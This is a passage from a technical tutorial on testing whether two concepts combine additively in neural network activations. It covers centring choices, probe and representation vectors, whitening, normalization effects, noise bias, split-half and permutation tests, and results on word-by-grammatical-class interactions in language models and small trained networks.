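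Suppose the joint prompts are one word longer than the single-label prompts, and the extra word shifts every joint activation by (0, 0, 0.5). If the researcher centres the joint activations on the mean of the single-label prompts, an additive network with the main effects used above again has 4.8% of its energy outside A+B. Centring the joint activations on their own mean removes the shift, because it is the same in every cell.

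Any weighted average of the grid's own cell means is a safe centre for testing whether there is any excess. In an additive network, the difference between two such averages lies in A+B, so switching between them cannot create excess, although it can change the energy fractions. Using an average over other prompts or general text could create excess. Comparing the leftover vectors across cells can reveal a bad centre. An interaction sums to zero along every row and column, so if every cell has the same leftover vector, it comes from the choice of centre.

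Centring doesn't correct for a shift that varies between combinations. Some identity terms span several tokens, and the extra length may affect some joint prompts more than others. Estimating both the main effects and the joint subspace from one grid of joint prompts avoids comparing different types of prompt, but prompt lengths within the grid must still match. For comparisons of joint prompts with single-label ones, a useful control replaces one label in the joint prompt with a neutral word of the same length, as in "a tall woman." If the neutral word produces as much apparent excess as the identity label, prompt structure explains the excess better than the combination of identities does.

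### A concept may have more than one subspace

The definitions of A and B so far are based on averages. Many researchers instead train a classifier and treat the directions it uses as the concept's subspace, assuming that a good classifier's directions will match those computed from averages.

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, tested this assumption with four measures, two for how completely a subspace captures its own concept and two for how well it excludes another:

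- **Retention:** how accurately a probe can predict the concept from the subspace. Higher is better.
- **Leakage:** how accurately a probe can predict it from everything outside the subspace. Lower is better.
- **Purity:** the error rate of a probe that predicts another concept from the subspace. Higher is better.
- **Interference:** the error rate for the other concept after deleting the subspace. Lower is better.

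They compared five ways of estimating a subspace, with a random subspace as a baseline. Multinomial logistic regression (MLR) uses the weights of an ordinary classifier. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds directions along which the classes are far apart relative to the spread within each class. Centroid principal component analysis (CPCA) takes the span of the class averages, so it is the closest of the five to the definition of A and B. COV uses the covariance between activations and labels. LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, does the same after rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.

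The first experiment used BERT, a language model from 2018, to process short biographies, each labeled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. The researchers used separate data to find each subspace, to train the probes and to test them. The scores below are percentages, and the last row gives the best value each measure could be expected to reach.

| Estimator | Gender retention | Gender leakage | Profession retention | Profession leakage | Profession purity | Profession interference |
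|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR | 99.3 | 98.7 | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| CPCA | 99.2 | 58.2 | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| COV | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Random | 60.3 | 99.1 | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

A probe could predict gender from BERT's representations with 99.3% accuracy using either the subspace found with MLR or the one found with LEACE. But deleting the MLR subspace still let a new probe reach 98.7%, compared with 58.6% after deleting the LEACE subspace. BERT represents gender redundantly, so high probe accuracy within a subspace doesn't show that it is the only gender subspace.

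This matters for excess because a classifier can predict a concept without using every direction the concept affects. Suppose one concept contributes ±(2, 0, 1) and another contributes ±(0, 1, 0), with no interaction. A probe that uses only the first coordinate predicts the first concept perfectly. If we use that coordinate alone as A, 16.7% of the energy lies outside A+B, and all of it comes from the first concept's main effect. Checking leakage as well as retention would reveal the problem.

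Low leakage is not sufficient either. A probe could predict gender from the CPCA profession subspace with 99.2% accuracy, since a purity of 0.8% is an error rate. This is probably because some professions in the biographies are mostly male or mostly female, so a profession's average also reflects its gender balance. A balanced grid of profession and gender would remove that contribution from the averages.

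The measures also depend on the order of the two concepts. Deleting LEACE's gender subspace raised errors in predicting profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, while deleting its profession subspace raised errors in predicting gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Naowarat and colleagues attribute the difference to the subspaces' dimensions, because a single gender direction is unlikely to overlap much with the directions for 28 professions. A researcher who checked only the gender subspace might conclude that the two concepts were separate.

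A second experiment used HuBERT, a speech model, with 39 speech sounds and 40 speakers. When the speakers used to estimate the subspace differed from those used to test it, LEACE's retention for speaker identity was 48.9%, compared with 79.9% for the full activations. Estimating and testing on the same speakers brought the scores close to their best values. Using 1,172 speakers and more dimensions also helped, but the larger subspaces contained more information about speech sounds.

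For an excess test, A should be estimated from the same concept values as J, because a subspace estimated from 40 words may not contain the main effects of 40 other words, and whatever it misses will look like excess. Naowarat and colleagues used only linear probes and compared only two concepts at a time, so their results don't show how much of the leftover information is specific to combinations.

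Even with no redundancy, the direction that a network adds for a concept can differ from the best direction for reading it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call these the representation vector and the probe vector. If the activation is the sum of each feature's value zᵢ times its representation vector aᵢ, the probe vector bᵢ must have an inner product close to 1 with aᵢ and close to 0 with every other feature's representation vector. Neither condition requires aᵢ and bᵢ to point in the same direction.

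Garg and colleagues prove that the two can be nearly orthogonal. They start with a set of nearly perpendicular unit vectors, one called cᵢ for each feature and two spare ones called a* and b*, and define

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa*  and  bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*

The inner product of aᵢ and bᵢ is about 1, because only the cᵢ parts overlap, so the probe works. But both vectors have length √(1 + λ²), so the cosine of the angle between them is about 1/(1 + λ²). With λ = 3, the cosine is 0.1 and the angle is about 84°. The representation vectors of different features are only about 26° apart because they all contain 3a*.

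In such a network, building A and B from probe vectors would leave the cell means almost entirely outside A+B, even if the concepts combined additively. An excess test needs A and B to be built from representation vectors, because the cell means are sums of those vectors.

The construction proves only that this is possible. Garg and colleagues also show that if both vectors have lengths close to 1 and the probes recover the features accurately, the two vectors must point in nearly the same direction. For real activations, a simple check is to measure the angle between a trained probe and the difference between the corresponding class averages. If the angle is large, the probe is a poor substitute for the main effect.

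### The choice of inner product

LEACE's rescaling of the activations raises a further problem, because angles and energy fractions depend on how we measure length. The usual inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, giving every coordinate equal weight. If we multiply one coordinate of the activations by ten and divide the weights applied to it by ten, the next layer receives exactly the same input, but the angles between activations change.

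If the interaction is zero, it remains zero after any invertible linear transformation. The transformation also preserves the dimensions of J and A+B, and vectors inside A+B stay inside the transformed A+B. Whether any excess exists therefore doesn't depend on the inner product, but the angle and size of the excess do.

Whitening, a common transformation, rescales the space so that a chosen set of vectors varies equally in every direction. If we whiten the previous section's worked example using its own cell means, each of its three directions carries a third of the energy, so the interaction's share rises from 4.8% to 33.3%. It would also be 33.3% if the interaction were ten times smaller. After whitening in this way, the energy fraction depends only on how many of the dimensions belong to the interaction, not on the interaction's size.

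Whitening has a stronger justification at the last layer of a language model. The model scores each possible next token (a word or word fragment) by the inner product of the final activation with that token's vector, called an unembedding. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, point out that we can apply any invertible transformation to the unembeddings and a compensating one to the activations without changing the model's predictions. Training alone therefore doesn't determine which inner product to use.

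A causal inner product makes two concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes. In practice, whitening the unembeddings gives an estimate of this product. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) writes it as uᵀΣ⁻¹v for two vectors u and v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses such a product to compare concepts and treats values near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable.

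Park and colleagues used whitening to test a prediction about categories. If the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus an extra part, that part should be orthogonal to the "animal" vector. They checked this for 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in the model Gemma-2B. The cosines between the extra parts and the broader categories' vectors were close to zero after whitening, but not under the ordinary inner product.

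Other evidence on whitening is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks vectors into many candidate features, and found no meaningful features without whitening. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that unrelated concepts tend to be nearly orthogonal even under the ordinary inner product. *Concepts Whisper* found that concepts in 17 models tended to lie away from the directions in which the unembeddings vary most, though syntax was an exception in six of the eight models tested on English. Because whitening shrinks those directions and enlarges the others, it could raise the energy share of one concept and lower that of another for reasons unrelated to how the concepts combine.

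The main objection is that whitening makes almost everything look orthogonal. The blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the analysis of Park and colleagues with emotions and with nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster," "penguin" and "jelly." Words for joy have values near zero along the direction for sadness, although we might expect negative values for opposites. The nonsense categories show the same orthogonality as the animal categories, and so do random, untrained unembeddings.

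The post's explanation starts with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens, so whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular to each other. If three such vectors of length 1 are grouped into an invented category, their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting this average from the first token's vector, (1, 0, 0), leaves (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). This difference is perpendicular to the average, whatever the tokens mean.

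Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines that typically differ from zero by about 1/√2048, or 0.022. According to the post, we should therefore expect a cosine near zero by default.

Park and colleagues' paper contains controls that partly answer this objection. In one, they replaced the parent category with a random category and found cosines far from zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the control would give large cosines even if all the categories were orthogonal. If two category vectors are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting one from the other gives a vector with a cosine of −0.71 to the one subtracted.

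In a second, more convincing control, the researchers shuffled the unembeddings so that tokens no longer had the right vectors. The orthogonality remained because every word in the child category also belongs to the parent, as in the three-token example. The researchers then estimated each category from its own random 70% of tokens, so that the child's words were no longer all among the parent's. With the real unembeddings the cosines stayed near zero, but with the shuffled ones they moved to about −0.2, roughly nine times the typical magnitude for random directions.

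This shows that the result for WordNet categories reflects the words' meanings, probably a component that members of a category share. It does not explain why joy and sadness look unrelated, and it does not make a right angle between two arbitrary concepts informative. A study that relies on whitened angles needs the same kind of shuffled control for its own concepts.

Park and colleagues also say that their technique works only for the final layer and that the geometry of internal layers is an open question. For activations from internal layers, it makes sense to report first the results that don't depend on the inner product, such as whether the interaction is zero, and then angles and energy fractions under several inner products. If the apparent size of the excess varies greatly between them, there is little reason to prefer one value.

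### Normalization can create an interaction

Most language models contain a normalization step that can turn an additive representation into a non-additive one. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes how each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, but takes its input from a normalized copy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formulas for the two main versions of normalization. LayerNorm, the older one, subtracts the mean of the activation's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, and LayerNorm also adds another learned constant to each.

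The subtraction and the learned constants preserve additivity because they treat every activation the same way. The division can break it because the divisor depends on the whole activation. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) calls this an "all-to-all interaction" because every input feature affects the divisor, and the divisor affects every output. The paper's method handles this by treating the variance as a separate feature.

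Let s(a,b) be the factor by which normalization rescales a cell mean. An additive cell mean becomes

s(a,b)μ + s(a,b)α(a) + s(a,b)β(b)

The last two terms still lie in A+B. The first term points along the grand mean, and its length now depends on the combination. Rescaling can therefore move the cell means outside A+B in only one direction, given by the part of the grand mean outside A+B. If the grand mean lies inside A+B, there is no excess, though there can still be an interaction.

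For example, let the grand mean be (0, 0, 6) and the main effects ±(4, 0, 0) and ±(2, 3, 0). Dividing each additive cell mean by its length gives:

| Cell | Before | Length | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+,+) | (6, 3, 6) | 9 | (0.667, 0.333, 0.667) |
| (+,−) | (2, −3, 6) | 7 | (0.286, −0.429, 0.857) |
| (−,+) | (−2, 3, 6) | 7 | (−0.286, 0.429, 0.857) |
| (−,−) | (−6, −3, 6) | 9 | (−0.667, −0.333, 0.667) |

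Before normalization, the third coordinate is the same in every cell. Afterward it is lower in the matching cells, because those vectors were longer and normalization shrank them more. Splitting the new cell means into main effects and interaction gives an interaction term of (0, 0, −0.095) when the signs match and (0, 0, 0.095) when they differ. This term lies entirely outside the new A+B and accounts for 2.2% of the energy. The lengths differ because the two concepts' directions are not perpendicular. If they were, and the grand mean were perpendicular to both, all four cells would have the same length and normalization would create no interaction.

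The normalized activations really are non-additive, and later layers could use the interaction, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything specific to the combination. To rule out normalization as the cause, a researcher can measure the activations before normalization, or delete the grand mean's direction from both J and A+B and repeat the test. If the excess spans several directions, one rescaling of additive cell means can't account for it.

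That limit is only approximate for real data, because a model normalizes each activation separately and the researcher then averages the results. Normalization shrinks longer activations more, so whatever distinguishes the sentences that produce them can affect the average, possibly in other directions. Earlier layers may also have created interactions from additive inputs, as Houghton and colleagues found in small networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Measuring before the current normalization step does not remove those interactions.

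## How much apparent excess does noise produce?

The examples so far used exact cell means. In practice, researchers estimate these means from a limited number of inputs, and the estimation errors look much like excess. Even in a perfectly additive network, these errors can easily account for 5% of the energy, nearly all of it outside A+B.

### Why noise falls outside the combined span

Suppose a network has 4,096-dimensional activations, and within each cell every coordinate varies across inputs with a variance of 1, independently of the other coordinates. We call this variation noise, although it may reflect the rest of the sentence and the network may use it. With 20 inputs per cell, averaging cuts the variance of each coordinate to 1/20, so the error in a cell mean has an expected squared length of 4,096/20, or about 205.

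In a two-by-two grid, the interaction for the (+,+) cell is

γ(+,+) = ¼ [m(+,+) − m(+,−) − m(−,+) + m(−,−)]

The sum of four independent errors has a variance of 4/20 per coordinate. Multiplying the sum by ¼ divides its variance by 16, to 1/80. Over 4,096 coordinates, the estimated interaction therefore has an expected squared length of 51.2, even though the true interaction is zero.

How large that looks depends on the main effects. Suppose their true squared lengths add up to 920. Noise adds 51.2 to the estimate of each one as well, so the centred energy per cell is about 1,074, and the estimated interaction makes up 4.8% of it. This happens to match the genuine interaction in the earlier worked example. More inputs help, but slowly:

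| Inputs per cell | Expected squared length of estimated interaction | Share of centred energy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 204.8 | 13.3% |
| 20 | 51.2 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 10.2 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.1% |

Noise of this kind has no preferred direction, and A+B has only two of the 4,096 dimensions, so we should expect 0.05% of the estimated interaction to lie inside A+B. After centring, the four noisy cell means almost always span three dimensions, the most they can. Whether or not the network is additive, we will therefore count one excess dimension and find an angle close to 90° between the estimated interaction and A+B.

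Noise produces more apparent excess in larger grids. If neither concept had any effect, the interaction would still account for a third of the centred energy in a two-by-two grid and 74% in a 60 × 4 grid, because these are its shares of the available dimensions.

The bias can also distort comparisons between networks. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that the error in a token's average grows with how much its representation changes between contexts, and that better models have more of this variation. A better model could appear to have a larger interaction for this reason alone.

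The bias is predictable. In this example, the squared length of the estimated interaction would fall between about 49 and 53 in 95% of experiments. A value of 51 would be no evidence of an interaction, but 60 would be strong evidence.

### Two kinds of chance

Researchers judge whether a score is surprising by comparing it with a null distribution, the scores they would expect if a particular hypothesis were true. The random-subspace null assumes that two subspaces are unrelated. The additive null assumes that the concepts' contributions add and that everything else is noise. Testing for excess requires the additive null, but published work on concept subspaces often uses the random-subspace null.

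A random direction in d dimensions has an expected squared cosine of r/d with a fixed r-dimensional subspace, which is tiny in a large network. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that random low-rank subspaces in about 4,000 dimensions had a mean principal angle of about 88.7°. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) gives an exact formula for the distribution of the largest angle between two random subspaces of equal dimension, but simulation is usually simpler.

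Real subspaces easily exceed the overlap expected of random ones. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, between 78% and 91% of pairs of arithmetic concepts were more closely aligned than random subspaces. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared subspaces for a model's persona across four domains, including medicine and code. Their average squared cosine was 0.513, about 657 times the random value. But subspaces for style overlapped even more, at 0.801, and a permutation test found no evidence that persona subspaces overlapped more than style subspaces (p = 0.9885).

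Beating one null tells us nothing about the other, because any combination of results is possible:

| Network | Overlap of estimated interaction with A+B, compared with random subspaces | Energy of estimated interaction, compared with additive data |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, with equal noise in every direction | At chance | At chance |
| Additive, with noise concentrated along A+B | Above chance | At chance |
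| True interaction outside A+B | At or below chance | Above chance |
| True interaction inside A+B | Above chance | Above chance |

The first and third rows matter most for excess. An estimated interaction that is nearly orthogonal to A+B could be a new direction the network uses for the combination or pure noise, and comparing it with random subspaces can't distinguish the two.

The second row is realistic because activations vary much more along some directions than others. If all the noise were spread evenly over 50 directions that included A+B, the expected overlap with a two-dimensional A+B would be 4% instead of 0.05%. A null built from the network's own activations accounts for this uneven variation.

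*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) used such a null to compare two directions in models playing 144 simple games. One direction encoded how strongly the payoffs favored an action, and the other encoded the model's choice. Because payoffs and choices were correlated, the two directions would have been somewhat aligned anyway. The null therefore came from permuting the games in a way that preserved this correlation but broke its link to the activations. In three of the four models, the directions were more closely aligned than under this null, but only in later layers.

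A stricter null can remove most of an apparent effect. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) removed what all the models had in common, then looked for directions that different model families shared. Only about 9% of the raw overlap exceeded a null that matched the size of the models' differences.

Statisticians who look for structure shared by two data sets have used separate thresholds for these questions. *Angle-based joint and individual variation explained* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) calculates one threshold from the angles between random subspaces and another from how far noise could separate two estimates of the same direction. In one simulated case, both principal angles were smaller than expected for random subspaces but larger than noise around a shared direction could explain, so the subspaces were related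 but did not share those directions. *Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)* (2022) also keeps the two thresholds separate.

### Cancelling noise with split halves

One remedy is to estimate the interaction twice, from different inputs, and measure how well the estimates agree:

1. **Split the data.** Randomly divide the inputs in each cell into two halves.
2. **Estimate each half separately.** Calculate the main effects and interactions from the first half, then again from the second.
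3. **Multiply across halves.** Take the inner product of the two estimates of each interaction vector, and add up the results over all cells.
4. **Do the same for the main effects.** This removes the bias from the total energy as well.
5. **Repeat with new splits.** Average the results, then divide the interaction's energy by the total.

If the errors in the two estimates are e₁ and e₂, step 3 gives

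(γ + e₁)·(γ + e₂) = ‖γ‖² + γ·e₂ + e₁·γ + e₁·e₂

The last three terms average to zero when the errors are independent. The squared length of a single estimate is biased because it contains e₁·e₁, which is always positive.

In our example, each half has 10 inputs per cell, so each estimate has a squared length of about 102. But the inner product of the two estimates averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Averaging over many splits reduces this to about 1.1.

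Averaging over every possible split is equivalent to a formula that *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses for a different measure. For n activations x₁ to xₙ in one cell, it estimates the squared length of the true mean as

(‖Σxᵢ‖² − Σ‖xᵢ‖²) / (n(n−1))

The subtraction removes each activation's product with itself, the source of the bias. This version uses all the data and needs no random splits.

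Both versions can give negative estimates when the true value is close to zero. *The Geometry of Updates* replaces negative estimates with a tiny positive number before calculating ratios. Doing the same when averaging over many label pairs would be a mistake, because it would remove only the negative errors and bring back a positive bias.

Splitting works even if some cells are noisier than others. Houghton and colleagues, who use it to measure the size of each component, reported an interaction in only about 5% to 6% of simulations that contained none. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) shows that a similar estimator is unbiased and that its variance still shrinks at the same rate when shared causes make the noise correlated. But *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains that noise shared between the two halves doesn't cancel.

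Prompts often share noise because they come from the same template or document, so all inputs from one source should go into the same half. No split can remove a difference that affects every input in a cell, such as the one in the past-tense example in the previous section.

### Permuting under the additive model

Splitting the data corrects the estimated size of the interaction. We can shuffle the additive model's residuals to find out how often an additive network would produce an equally strong result.

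The usual score for this is an F-ratio, which divides the interaction's variation by the variation within cells, after adjusting each for its degrees of freedom, the number of independent contributions it contains. *From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data* (2026), a tutorial on ANOVA for many variables at once, writes it as

F = (SS_interaction / df_interaction) / (SS_residual / df_residual)

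SS is a sum of squared lengths over all inputs. In our example, the interaction's SS is 80 × 51.2, or 4,096, with one degree of freedom. The variation within cells is also about 4,096 per degree of freedom, so F is about 1 when there is no interaction. A true interaction with a squared length of 46 (4.8% of the true energy) would raise F to about 1.9.

The permutation test then has four steps:

1. **Fit the additive model.** Subtract the grand mean and the appropriate main effects from every activation. What remains is its residual.
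2. **Shuffle the residuals.** Move whole residual vectors between inputs at random, and add each one to the additive prediction for its new cell.
3. **Start the analysis again.** Recalculate the cell means, main effects, interaction and F from the shuffled data.
4. **Calculate a p-value.** After K shuffles, p = (b + 1)/(K + 1), where b is the number of shuffled data sets whose F is at least as large as the real one.

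Step 3 must repeat every choice that depended on the data. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studied a direction that runs from small-scale to large-scale social roles. Evidence for the order of the roles was strong when the direction stayed fixed during permutation, but weaker when it was recomputed for each permutation. Keeping A+B fixed could similarly make an excess test look more decisive than it is.

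Shuffling the labels themselves removes the main effects as well as the interaction. In a two-by-two grid of shuffled labels, the interaction makes up about a third of the centred energy, so a real interaction with a 10% share would look unusually small. Using F instead of the energy share largely fixes this. According to the tutorial, shuffling labels freely can give powerful but only approximate tests, while shuffling residuals works very well for balanced designs but less reliably for unbalanced ones.

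*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses a permutation test for a different purpose. It shuffles the order of the coordinates separately in each of eight conditions, which destroys any directions the conditions share, including main effects. Beating this null is therefore evidence that the conditions share structure, which is closer to evidence for additivity than against it.

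Shuffling residuals assumes that any residual could equally well have occurred in any cell. This is false if activations vary more for verbs than for nouns, in which case the split-half estimate is more trustworthy. It is also false if several inputs are near-copies. Twenty prompts made from five templates contain less independent information than twenty unrelated sentences, and treating them as unrelated can make a result look more significant than it is. The tutorial suggests averaging near-copies first.

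### Estimating subspaces from separate data

A subspace fits some of the noise in the inputs used to estimate it, so it can appear to capture those inputs better than it does. The standard precaution is to estimate the subspace from one set of inputs and test it on another, but this can make noise look like excess.

Suppose the two main effects in our example are at right angles and have squared lengths of 720 and 200. If we estimate their directions from 10 inputs per cell, each estimate contains an error with a squared length of about 102, which tilts it away from the true direction. Even if we then test the subspace spanned by these estimates on exact cell means from an additive network, 12% of the stronger main effect's energy and 34% of the weaker one's will fall outside it. This is 17% of the total energy.

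*Bias-Corrected Subspace Intersection* (Song, Yang and Ma, 2026) calls this problem leakage and estimates the share of a direction that leaks out of the true subspace as roughly aσ²/ŝ². Here a is the number of dimensions outside the subspace, σ² is the noise variance, and ŝ is the direction's observed singular value. Weak directions leak the most, as in our example.

To avoid mistaking leakage for excess, we can subtract the main effects before projecting. Let P be the projection onto an A+B estimated from a third set of inputs. The energy outside A+B is then

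γ̂₁ᵀ(I − P)γ̂₂

where γ̂₁ and γ̂₂ are the interaction estimates from the two halves. If the network is additive, this averages zero however inaccurate P is, because neither estimate contains any main effect. If there is a true interaction, errors in P can still misplace it. An interaction that really lay along the weaker main effect would appear to be about one-third outside A+B if P came from 10 inputs per cell.

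Sometimes the two subspaces have to come from different prompts, such as single-label prompts for A+B and joint prompts for J. Noise then makes them look further apart than they are. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Joint estimation of high-dimensional spiked covariance matrices via a partially shared subspace*, calculate the size of this effect for large samples. Their formula depends on c, the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs, and on ℓ, the variance along a direction when the noise variance is 1. The cosine between the estimated direction and the true one approaches

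φ = √[(1 − c/(ℓ−1)²) / (1 + c/(ℓ−1))]

With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, c is 4. A direction with 11 times the noise variance then has a φ of 0.83. If two independent data sets both contain this direction at the same strength, the cosine between their estimates will be about 0.83², or 0.69. The estimates will be about 47° apart even though the true directions are identical. With c at 4, a direction with less than three times the noise variance can't be recovered.

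Yoon and colleagues correct for this by working out each direction's true strength from its observed strength, which noise inflates. They then calculate how much the cosine should have shrunk and use that value as the cutoff for counting directions as shared. Song and colleagues instead rescale the estimated directions so that they all leak by the same amount, subtract that amount, and then look for the shared subspace. They prove that this makes one part of the error smaller by a factor of about √(n/r) than in the existing bound for the method of Feng and colleagues, where n is the number of dimensions and r is the number of shared directions. For four shared directions in 4,096 dimensions, the factor would be 32.

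These corrections were designed to find what two subspaces share. They could show that part of J matches A+B despite large observed angles, but they don't replace a test of the interaction. Song and colleagues' method also requires the noise level and the number of directions in each subspace as inputs.

### Choosing directions and measuring uncertainty

The number of directions can be hard to estimate. Yoon and colleagues simulated two data sets that shared five directions, which were not always the strongest. With 200 dimensions and samples of 50 and 200 inputs, four methods gave average estimates of 0.1, 3.0, 12.1 and 13.6. With five times as many dimensions and inputs, the average estimate from their own method rose from 3.0 to 4.96, but the other three were still far from five.

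Feng and colleagues warn that most automatic methods tend to keep too many directions, because they are designed to predict well and a little extra noise usually helps prediction. In their simulated example, keeping too few directions missed the shared one, because most of it was in the third-strongest component of one data set. The noise threshold became so loose when too many were kept that it no longer ruled out directions 45° apart. They recommend trying several values for the number of directions kept.

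A permutation test is a more principled way to choose the cutoff. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* shuffles a concept's labels 1,000 times and keeps each direction whose singular value exceeds 99% of the corresponding shuffled values. We can select interaction directions with the same rule by shuffling the residuals. But it is best to test the interaction's total energy first, because that doesn't require choosing a rank.

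Bootstrapping can show how precise an estimate is by repeatedly resampling the inputs with replacement and recalculating the score. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* used it to show that the subspaces for different model behaviors were stable and far above a random baseline. Such stability shows that a subspace is well estimated, but not whether the network is additive.

A simple bootstrap of the interaction's squared length gives badly wrong intervals because resampling adds more noise to an already noisy estimate. In our example, the bootstrap values would center on about 100, although the true value is zero. Resampling before splitting also fails, because copies of the same input can land in both halves. The researcher should instead split first, resample within each half, and then take the inner product. The resulting intervals tend to be too wide, and therefore cautious,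 when the interaction is close to zero. For a claim about words in general, the researcher should resample words as well as sentences.

### A testing procedure

These methods fit together as follows:

1. **Plan the test.** Choose the layers, label pairs, centre and inner product before looking at the results. Collect the same number of independent inputs for every cell, and set some aside for estimating A+B.
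2. **Measure the interaction.** Use split halves to estimate its size and its share of the centred energy, and keep any negative values.
3. **Test additivity.** Shuffle the residuals of the additive model and calculate a p-value from F.
4. **Correct for the number of tests.** Include every layer and label pair examined, not just those reported.
5. **Locate the interaction.** Where additivity fails, use the inputs set aside in step 1 to estimate A+B, and calculate how much of the interaction lies outside it. Random subspaces are a useful comparison at this stage, because the question is now whether the interaction is related to A+B.
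6. **Report uncertainty.** Give bootstrap intervals for both the interaction's size and the part outside A+B. A tiny interaction can be statistically significant in a high-dimensional space.
7. **Check the whole procedure.** Run it on simulated additive data with the same main effects and noise as the real activations. About 5% of uncorrected tests should be positive at the 5% level. Then add interactions of known size to find the smallest one the test can detect.

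Step 4 can change the conclusion. Testing 10 label pairs in each of 32 layers gives 320 tests, and on average 16 of them will be positive at the 5% level even if the network is additive everywhere. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/320, or about 0.00016. The smallest possible p-value with K shuffles is 1/(K + 1), so each test needs at least 6,399 shuffles to reach this threshold.

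The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results, rather than the chance of any false positive. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank/320, and counts that result and every result with a smaller p-value as positive. This procedure suits a broad search for layers worth studying further, but Bonferroni is better for a claim about one particular layer.

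Neighboring layers usually give similar results because each adds to the same residual stream. The Bonferroni correction remains valid but can be too strict. An alternative is to apply each shuffle to every layer, put the layers' F-ratios on a common scale, and record the largest. Comparing the real F-ratios with these maximums corrects for all the layers at once. It also prevents a run of 10 adjacent positive layers from counting as 10 independent discoveries.

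## What does the test show for words used in different grammatical roles?

Houghton and colleagues ran much of this procedure on six real language models. All six had an interaction between word and grammatical class, and most of it lay outside the combined span. But many small networks they trained on artificial languages also developed an interaction, even when the language contained none.

### Checking the measure

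The researchers first tested their split-half measure of the interaction's size on 252,000 sets of artificial activations, generated without a network and with main effects and interactions of known size. They analyzed these sets the same way as the language models. With 24 observations per cell and at least 768 dimensions, the median estimate was 10.1% for an interaction with 10% of the energy and 3.2% for one with 3%.

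When the true interaction was zero, the median estimate was also zero, and 97.5% of the estimates were below 1%. Raising the variation within cells to 50 times the variation between them did not inflate the estimates.

### Interactions from additive input

Each artificial language has a vocabulary of 600 tokens. An observation combines one of 60 word forms, one of four classes and one of 400 contexts, which together determine the probability of each possible next token:

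P(next token) = softmax(3 × [w₁ item + w₂ class + w₃ interaction + w₄ context])

Each term in the brackets is a list of 600 scores, and softmax converts their weighted sum into probabilities. The interaction term gives every pairing of form and class its own random pattern, centred so that it contains no main effect. The researchers varied the weights, including setting w₃ to zero, and spread the interaction over 4, 16, 64 or 177 directions. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 256 units, using five random seeds for each setup, for 37,800 runs in total.

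Half of these networks were linear. Their hidden activation is a weighted sum of one vector for the form, one for the class and one for the context, so it is additive whatever the language contains. This layer therefore can't represent even a planted interaction, and the small interactions measured there must be estimation error.

The other half passed the sum through ReLU. Those with wider hidden layers represented more of a planted interaction. Very narrow networks were also unstable. With eight units, two runs on the same language typically differed by 70 percentage points in the share of energy due to the word, compared with 16 points for 32 units.

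When the language contained no interaction, 45% of the ReLU runs gave a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, compared with about 5% of the simulations without a network. The networks therefore probably created these interactions. The interactions were small, with a median of 0.56% of the energy in the widest networks.

A single ReLU unit can show how this happens. Suppose each of two concepts adds 1 or −1 to the unit's input. The four inputs are 2, 0, 0 and −2, which are additive, but ReLU turns them into 2, 0, 0 and 0. The unit is active only when both concepts add 1, and a third of its centred energy is interaction. A second unit that receives the same inputs plus 2 outputs 4, 2, 2 and 0, which is still additive.

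In the two-dimensional activation formed by the two units, both main effects point along (1, 2) and the interaction points along (1, 0). The angle between these directions is about 63°, so 80% of the interaction's energy lies outside the main effects' combined span. A nonlinear step can therefore create excess from purely additive input.

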